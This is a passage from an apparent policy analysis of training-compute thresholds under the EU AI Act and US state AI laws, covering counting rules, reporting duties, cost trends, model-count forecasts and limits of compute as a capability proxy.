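| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | No stated rule |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain | No | No stated rule |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | No stated rule |
| Training a reward model | No | No stated rule |
| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No | No stated rule |
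| Testing the finished model | No | No stated rule |

Synthetic data could make a large difference to the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation behind all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 operations generating private data and 9 × 10^25 training on it. The Commission would count 1.1 × 10^26. An American developer could argue that generating data is not part of a "training run" and report only 9 × 10^25, which is below the state thresholds. The developer might lose that argument, but the definition doesn't settle the question.

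Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts. Under the Commission's rules, these attempts appear to count as private synthetic data, even if they score badly. The state laws count "reinforcement learning" without specifying whether that covers generating the attempts, scoring them, adjusting the model afterwards, or all three.

The treatment of distillation is more generous to developers. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a parent model and 5 × 10^24 to distill it into a smaller one can leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's total, which then falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the company had instead made the new model by merging the parameters of existing ones, it would have had to count the training of each. Yet a distilled model also gets much of its ability from another model's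 training. The first version of New York's law counted some distilled models as frontier models, according to Willkie (2025), but the amended definition no longer mentions them.

Discarded training runs are harder to classify. The Commission leaves out computation that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", which seems to exclude a large run that a developer abandons before starting again from scratch. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy a day old, the lost day did not contribute to the final model either, but a developer who counts chips and hours will include that day unless they subtract it.

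The Commission also uses a narrower count for models that do not pose systemic risk. To decide whether a model has passed 10^23, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting its parameters. The broader count applies to the 10^25 threshold, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

Developers can save time by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second at 8 bits. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but total processing performance, the measure in the US chip rules, gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. The state laws cover "integer or floating-point operations" and don't weight them by precision. The EU's Act refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that used integer operations for part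 of its training would have a clearer duty to count them under New York's law than under the EU's.

The Commission has said that its list of exceptions may change as the technology does. If it counted the compute used to train parent models, for example, many distilled models would move above 10^25 without any change to the Act. American officials had similar power over MTOPS.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

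Developers keep working on their models after the main training run and often after release. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of that run as part of the life of one model, so the operations are added to a single total. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning will pass 10^25, possibly months after customers began using the model.

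Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for the 405-billion-parameter example.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. For a dense model, the original training run took 6 × parameters × original tokens, and training on extra text takes 6 × parameters × extra tokens. The parameters cancel, so the limit is a third as many tokens as the original developer used, or 5.2 trillion in the example. A fixed number of operations would have let someone modifying a small model use far more text than someone modifying a large one.

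Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model. This fixed threshold is 30 percent of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3 percent for a model trained with 10^27.

Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the Commission provided a fallback threshold for companies that do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. The fallback is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company modifying the 405-billion-parameter model could thus use 1.3 × 10^25 operations without becoming liable if it knew the original total, but only about a quarter as much if it did not.

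The rule may also leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The first company stayed below 10^25, and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so neither would normally have to notify the Commission. But the one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

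So far the rule has probably affected very few companies. While the rule was still a draft, the EU's AI Office knew of no existing modification large enough to bring systemic-risk duties, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission described the threshold as mainly forward-looking, since it expects companies to spend more on modifications. Most companies that exceed the threshold have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

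The American laws have no such fraction. New York applies its duties to a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition. On the most natural reading, this excludes a company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it using little computing power. The original developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version, but New York lets each large developer describe in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. A company that made frequent small improvements could argue that none of them was substantial.

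### Who has to report, and when

The EU's AI Act places these duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Those that expect to stay below the threshold must keep checking the total for as long as they develop the model.

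The notice must give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. Given the 30 percent margin, the second figure means very little, but the explanation lets officials check the assumptions. In the same notice, a company can argue, with evidence, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that a highly capable model is safe because of the company's precautions, since it regards managing those precautions as the purpose of the duties. A company that fails to notify may face a fine.

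The state laws also cover models still in training, but they mostly require reports when a developer releases a model or has a safety incident. In New York, a frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. From January 2027, a developer with revenue above $500 million must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops or operates a frontier model in Illinois.

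The laws differ most over models that a company keeps for its own use. The EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the market. The Commission interprets this to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a laboratory used only for its own research could still fall outside the duties. New York and Illinois require large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

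## Why more models cross a fixed compute line each year

A legal threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations stays fixed while developers keep making their training runs bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives growth by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, which is nearly as fast, at about 4.5-fold a year.

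Training runs can grow because operations get cheaper or because developers spend more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, and that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together these would increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year (1.49 × 3.5), close to the growth Epoch observed. Larger budgets account for roughly three-quarters of this growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, although the estimates don't all cover the same years. Either cause alone would bring more models over a fixed line, but higher spending would do so much faster.

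### The price of 10^26 operations

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69.4 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million.

The speed is about 40 percent of the peak for Nvidia's H100, in the middle of the 20 to 60 percent range in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The $2 is an assumption, but purchase prices suggest it is reasonable. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 in 2023, including its share of the server and network equipment, at $24,000 to $48,000, and assumed that hardware loses 36 percent of its value each year. A new chip therefore loses $1 to $2 of its value per hour in the first year, and the owner must also pay for electricity and staff.

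If price-performance improves 40 percent a year, a common estimate in earlier research, the $139 million run will cost about $26 million after five years. At the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI now estimates, it will cost about $19 million. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent, corresponds to a cost of $30 million to $11 million. These figures hold only if rental prices fall as fast as purchase prices.

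Price-performance hasn't improved steadily. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone extrapolating from the slow period would have expected the same run to cost $104 million after five years.

The price also depends on who is buying. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Part of the difference is that Google designs the chip and gets it at close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

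Developers can save more by training with 8-bit numbers. Epoch's 49 percent figure excludes this saving because it is based on total processing performance, which weights operations by precision. The legal thresholds count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that trained entirely at 8 bits and used the same share of the chip's peak speed would reach 10^26 operations for about $69 million instead of $139 million.

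### A compute limit beside a dollar limit

Suppose a legislature sets two limits today, one at 10^26 operations and one at $139 million, so that both cover the same runs. The table shows what happens to them if price-performance improves by 49 percent a year.

| Years after the law passes | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $139 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
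| 1 | $93 million | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $63 million | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $42 million | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 4 | $28 million | 4.9 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $19 million | 7.3 × 10^26 |

In the fifth year, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations is five times the compute limit but costs only about $95 million, which is below the dollar limit. If the law applies only to models that exceed both limits, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have, the compute limit is redundant from the first year on. If exceeding either limit is enough, the dollar limit is redundant instead.

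These figures are in constant 2025 dollars. If a dollar limit were not adjusted for inflation, the computation it allows would grow a little more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by 45 percent a year in ordinary dollars, so $139 million would buy about 6.4 × 10^26 operations after five years.

A dollar limit removes the effect of cheaper operations, but more runs will still cross it as budgets grow. If the largest run costs $139 million today and spending grows 3.5-fold a year, a developer that now spends a tenth as much will reach the limit in under two years.

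### Larger budgets

The leading companies' total spending on computation has grown about as fast as the cost of training. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests rather than for training.

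A training run of 10^26 operations has become a much smaller job for these companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. At the speed assumed above, the whole 2023 fleet would have needed 28 days to perform 10^26 operations, and the 2025 fleet about 41 hours. OpenAI wouldn't use its whole fleet for one run, because it also has to serve customers, but in 2025 it could have fitted such a run in alongside its other work fairly easily.

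Computing power across the industry is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49-fold improvement in price-performance implies that spending on chips grew about 70 percent a year. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

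The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has also doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Training runs can grow faster than the machines for a while if developers run them for longer or spread them over several sites. But if runs grow fivefold a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles each year. That can't go on for long, so forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold should allow for slower growth.

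### How long followers take

When the leading developer crosses a threshold, a developer that uses k times less compute is still a factor of k below it. If its runs then grow g-fold a year, it crosses after

years = log k / log g

With k = 100 and g = 4, the wait is 2 / 0.602, or about 3.3 years. The table gives the wait for other gaps and growth rates, including Epoch's fivefold growth for the largest runs and 2.5-fold growth for chip sales.

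| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | 2.5-fold growth a year | 4-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| One hundredth | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| One thousandth | 7.5 years | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |

The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so a follower waits as long at 10^26 as at 10^25. The wait depends on how fast the follower's own training runs grow, which may differ from the leader's rate. A university laboratory with a fixed budget gains only from cheaper operations. If each dollar bought 49 percent more operations every year, the laboratory would need 11.5 years to increase its training compute 100-fold. If prices stayed constant and its budget grew 3.5-fold a year, it would need 3.7 years.

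The formula also gives how long one developer takes to get from the EU's threshold to the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations, which is ten times higher. At fivefold growth a year, this is about 17 months. The first models to cross the two thresholds were released 23 months apart. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. That is growth of almost exactly fivefold a year, but the gap was longer than 17 months because training runs grow in jumps, and Grok-3 exceeded 10^26 by a factor of 4.6.

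### Counting the models so far

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations has 33 entries, the newest from the first half of 2025. The number must be much higher by now, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the following months. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33, and nine other companies made the rest. A regulator that deals mostly with companies therefore has less extra work than one that deals with each model separately, at least until more companies pass the threshold.

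Only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 on the list. The estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls it speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the American threshold. An undated Epoch summary lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26.

Most developers don't publish enough information for an outsider to calculate a model's training compute. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 estimates "high-precision", and it inferred many of the others from models' scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch lists another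 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but could be above it. The European Commission should get better figures, because developers have to report their own.

The count also depends on how a separate model is defined. Epoch leaves out new versions that a developer builds on an existing large model, so it counts GPT-4o once, no matter how often OpenAI updated it.

### Forecasts to 2030

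In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast how many notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, would exceed various training-compute thresholds. It first projected the largest training run of each year from the cost of the hardware, its performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimated how many models developers would release and assumed that their training compute would be distributed below the largest run roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, with a few models near the top and many far below. Finally, it counted the models above each threshold.

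Their middle scenario continues past trends, while the other two vary investment and the number of competitors.

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
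| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies have finished the machines already under construction. The number of models above 10^26 still rises about sixfold in three years, as other developers reach a level the leaders passed long before. At first the forecast depends heavily on how many developers are close to the leader, but by 2030 that number hardly affects it, because Epoch expects 10^26 to be an ordinary amount of compute for a notable model.

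Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also from 2025, extrapolates from a database of past models too. It forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306, and a median of 81 above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. Epoch's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year earlier, although it counts only notable ones. Kumar and Manning also expected the number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run to stay at about 14 to 16, so in their forecast more models cross a fixed threshold because it falls further behind the largest runs.

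So far the forecast for 10^25 looks about right. It rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028, an average of 64 percent a year. At that rate there would have been about 29 models in mid-2025, and Epoch's list had 33. But half a year is a short test, and researchers sometimes add older models to the list late.

The evidence for 10^26 is weaker. Epoch expected about ten models to cross that line by the start of 2026, but its public estimates show only three, including Grok 4 and, less certainly, Opus 4. Some of the gap may be due to models whose developers disclosed too little, or that came out after Epoch's list ends.

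But the growth of the largest training runs paused in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 used less compute in its main training run than GPT-4.5 had, although OpenAI's earlier pattern pointed to about 10^27 operations. Josh You told Transformer that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers. Developers had also found that they could improve a model more cheaply by training it further to reason through problems. Josh You didn't expect a main training run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

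The pause may affect the legal totals less, because the EU and the American states also count reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason. Transformer reported that the cost of this later training was already becoming comparable to the main run's.

### The case for letting coverage rise

A model that is dangerous because of what it can do doesn't become safer when other developers build equally capable ones. Suppose that in 2025 a model trained with 10^26 operations could have helped someone make a biological weapon. In 2030, a model with the same abilities could give the same help, even if training it cost $19 million instead of $139 million. More companies could afford to build one, so the state would have more models to examine, and a rule that covered 235 of them would be working as intended.

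This argument is weaker for the EU, whose law defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models. A threshold at 10^25 is now a fiftieth of the largest training run Epoch has identified, so it covers models far behind the leaders. The European Commission has said it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". The Commission also mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models, which would be a reason to stop covering an ability that was once alarming. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also argue that the threshold needs updating to remain effective.

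It fits the American state laws better, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a catastrophe does the same harm whatever the model's rank. But the legislator who wrote California's law defended its threshold by pointing to companies that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. If 10^26 operations cost $19 million, the law will reach much smaller companies, although those with yearly revenue of $500 million or less will be exempt from its heaviest duties. The EU has no such exemption from its systemic-risk duties, so a small company that crosses 10^25 has to test its model and report incidents much as Google does.

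Each additional model may also add less danger than the one before, because someone who can already use 200 capable models gains little from another. Mosbacher made a similar argument in 1989, when he said there was no point in restricting personal computers that anyone could buy elsewhere. But a new developer may have weaker security or fewer people to test its model, and one careless developer could undo the precautions of the rest. A regulator worried about this may need to pay more attention to the late arrivals than to the leaders.

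Even if a fixed threshold should cover more models each year, regulators still have to handle the additional models. Epoch AI concluded that governments with a fixed threshold would need to either greatly expand their capacity to regulate or change the threshold over time. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will also probably be able to do more than one trained with the same number in 2025, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

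## Why training compute says less about what a model can do

In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3.2. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about a fifth as many operations as that of GPT-4, released in 2023, but V3.2 scored much higher on standard tests. By these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers GPT-4 but not V3.2, unless the European Commission designates V3.2 separately.

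Training compute has become a weaker proxy for ability, but there were good reasons to choose it.

### The case for compute

A language model's "loss" measures how far off its predictions of the next token are. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly predictably as developers spend more operations on training. These regularities are known as scaling laws, and a simple one looks like this:

loss ≈ a × (training compute)^(−b)

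Researchers fit the constants a and b to a series of training runs. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent, whether from 10^20 operations to 10^21 or from 10^24 to 10^25. A developer can therefore train a few small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying for it.

Heim and Koessler based their 2024 defense of thresholds on these laws. Lower loss tends to come with greater capability, which tends to bring more risk because people can misuse the model for worse purposes and will rely on it for more important jobs. These links are imperfect. A skill such as getting the exact answer to a mathematics problem can jump suddenly as loss falls steadily, and larger models did worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Heim and Koessler therefore called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

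They also thought training compute was hard to game. If a rule depends on a test score, a developer may be able to lower the score without making the model much weaker. A developer who cuts training compute and changes nothing else gets a less capable and less dangerous model. But this holds only while training methods stay the same.

The argument also requires that training compute distinguish more capable models from less capable ones of about the same date. Epoch AI publishes figures that allow a rough check. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. For a sense of scale, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later, scores 158.

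| Model | Released | Training operations | Score (range of uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 (122–134) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 (140–148) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 (144–154) |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 (142–153) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 (146–158) |
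| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 (135–148) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 (143–152) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 (145–155) |

Four of these models came out in July and August 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5, which used the most compute, scored higher than Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, so compute was still somewhat useful for ranking models. But GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and Grok 4 used a hundred times as much as Qwen3-235B but led it by less than two points, well within the margin of error. Four models are too few for a proper test, and because researchers seldom test weak small models, compute looks less important than it is.

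Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first. If the estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right, the first claim was no longer true by the summer of 2025. New dangers may still appear first in large models, though not necessarily the largest, since all the most capable models appear to be large.

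### Better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or ways to choose the training text.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate, based on hundreds of language models, that better methods increased training efficiency more than 10,000-fold in ten years. That is about 2.5-fold a year, while training compute grew fivefold a year.

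*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a faster rate from test scores. The method treats a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, the researchers used families of models that one company had trained in much the same way at different sizes. Any improvement that extra compute can't explain then counts as a rise in b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

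For Meta's first LLaMA family, k was 0.18 and Δb was 0.30, which gives a gain of about fivefold a year. For LLaMA 2, k was 0.20 and Δb was 0.26, which gives about fourfold. The uncertainty is large, with 95 percent intervals of 2 to 10 for LLaMA and 1 to 10 for LLaMA 2. A gain of 1 would mean no progress at all, which is implausible, but these data are too limited to exclude it.

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 training operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year. Three years from now, it will take 10^25 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. The table shows results for other rates.

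| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^22 |

At any of these rates, if a model only just exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold, developers will be able to train an equally capable one below the threshold within a year. At the fivefold annual rate, training an equally capable model will take less compute than even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models after three years.

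The lower rows are doubtful, however, because efficiency gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments on individual innovations. Most helped about equally at every scale, but together they gave less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 10 percent of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Two other changes mattered more. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, which can relate all the tokens in a passage to one another at once. The other was a better division of compute between enlarging the model and training it on more text.

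The benefit of both changes grows with the amount of compute. A developer working at 10^20 operations would have gained much less from the past decade's research than the usual figures imply, while the companies with the most compute gained the most. This makes it less likely that anyone will soon reproduce today's leading models on a handful of chips. It does little to reassure a regulator whose threshold is 10^25 operations, because the gains there may be larger than average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also suggests that progress may be faster at 10^25 than at 10^21, but there was too little data to test this.

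As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses dangerous models, even though compute still largely predicts which models are the most capable. If every developer can use the same method, the one with the most compute still tends to build the best model. But an ability that once required 10^25 operations is just as dangerous in a model trained with 10^24, and a threshold set at 10^25 would miss that model.

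### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The AI company Cohere later turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Much of the evidence comes from small models. On the public Open LLM Leaderboard, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner training text, better training after the main run and better model designs.

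These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they compare models by parameter count rather than by the number of training operations. Developers had begun to train small models on far more text, so some of the improvement came from additional compute. Cohere also had a commercial interest here, since some of the efficient small models in the essay were its own.

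The critique also raises problems that would remain even if small models stopped improving. Two models may take the same number of operations to train although only one has had safety training, and a compute threshold treats them alike. Different kinds of models also need different amounts of compute. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that much but didn't appear clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the biological threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. The first two problems mostly lead a threshold to cover harmless models or rank models badly, but this loophole could let a dangerous model through.

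Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to rebut. Scaling laws forecast loss reasonably well, but researchers have often failed to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. So even when lawmakers set the threshold, nobody could explain why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which are an initial filter and only have to sort models roughly. Their reply was less complete on dangerous models that fall below a threshold. They said that other laws would cover some of these models and that any change in the link between compute and risk would probably be gradual.

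Other supporters of regulating compute had already accepted part of Hooker's argument. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that progress in hardware and software will make many such measures less effective over time. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast this would happen and how much a regulator should expect from a threshold used as a first filter.

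### Learning from a larger model

Developers also call the parent model in distillation the "teacher" and the smaller model the "student". The teacher might write millions of worked answers for the student to imitate. Learning from these answers takes much less compute than learning the same skills from ordinary text, because the answers are consistent and on the right subjects, while much of the text on web pages is irrelevant to those skills.

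Hooker cites Aya 23 8B as a product of distillation. It easily outperformed BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, despite having only 4.5 percent as many. Aya 23 8B was also two years newer, so distillation can't explain the whole difference.

The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a student model below the EU's training-compute threshold can be nearly as capable as a teacher model above it. Fenwick adds that developers may not be able to get around the law this way, because officials can also designate models on other grounds. But officials would first have to notice the student model, and the threshold was meant to spare them from examining every model.

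Distillation can cause a compute threshold to miss dangerous models. It can also make a ranking by training compute wrong, since a distilled model may be more capable than one that another company trained from scratch with several times the compute. The efficiency estimates above are conservative for setting thresholds because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models, which regulators also have to deal with. It excludes them because their own training compute explains only part of their ability.

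However, someone must first train the teacher model. A student nearly as capable as its teacher won't be the first model with a new dangerous ability, so a compute threshold can still alert officials when that ability first appears.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

In 2024, Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements after the main training run could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. But they thought such improvements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" to the level of models trained with orders of magnitude more compute, a prediction that later models have since tested. At the time, fine-tuning added little to total training compute, at most 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

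Developers soon began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning. Most of the text in the main training run contains finished answers rather than the work behind them. In reinforcement learning, the model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and learns to write out long chains of reasoning, notice mistakes and try another approach. An additional operation used for this practice can improve these skills more than one used for predicting text.

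According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the faster pace beginning in April 2024. METR, a group that tests AI models, has a similar measure, which tracks the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Progress on that measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the rise of models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, but the timing doesn't prove that this training caused the faster progress.

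OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days of each other in April 2025. Only o3 reasons at length before answering, and it scored 147 on Epoch's index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.1. Epoch had no estimate of either model's training compute, so o3's higher score may also be partly due to more training compute.

Heim and Koessler's prediction now looks too confident. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a more direct test of it. Moonshot released the model less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Better methods would account for a factor of only about two over that period if they made training five times more efficient each year, and about three if they made it ten times more efficient. Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning during the tests could explain the rest, as could an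 error in the speculative estimate of GPT-5's compute. Qwen3-235B also scored within two points of Grok 4 with a hundredth of the compute.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute a less reliable way to rank models by ability, more than it helps models escape the law. The EU and the American states count it toward their totals, so a developer that uses enough compute on it will cross the threshold. But two models with the same total can have quite different abilities if their developers divide compute differently between the main run and later training. A small amount of well-chosen reinforcement learning can also improve the abilities of a model that stays below the threshold.

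### More computation in use

Developers and users can also get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times. If a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. The user must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. Someone attacking a computer system can check whether the attack worked, but someone designing a pathogen has no quick and safe way to find out, so repeated attempts increase the danger from cyberattacks more than the danger from engineered pathogens.

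The extra computation is tiny compared with training. A model that uses 30 billion parameters on each token performs about 6 × 10^10 operations per token. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of a training run of 10^24 operations. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in 25 minutes, though the real time would be longer because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models.

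The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. If users can make a model more capable after training by running it with more computation, they can make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Adding that computation to the total would not be a simple fix, because the total would then also depend on how each user ran the model, which a developer could not know in advance.

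Ord also said that extra computation helps only up to a plateau, and that getting past it takes substantial research. Someone who ran a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. But Ord reproduced results from the ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract puzzles, in which performance did not plateau over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

Reinforcement learning seems to have raised the limit on how much models gain from extra computation. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), earlier models gained little from it, but reinforcement learning made later ones much better at using it. Smaller models can now use extra computation to imitate the abilities of larger ones, so criminals may turn to models they can download instead of trying to get around the safeguards on a company's best model.

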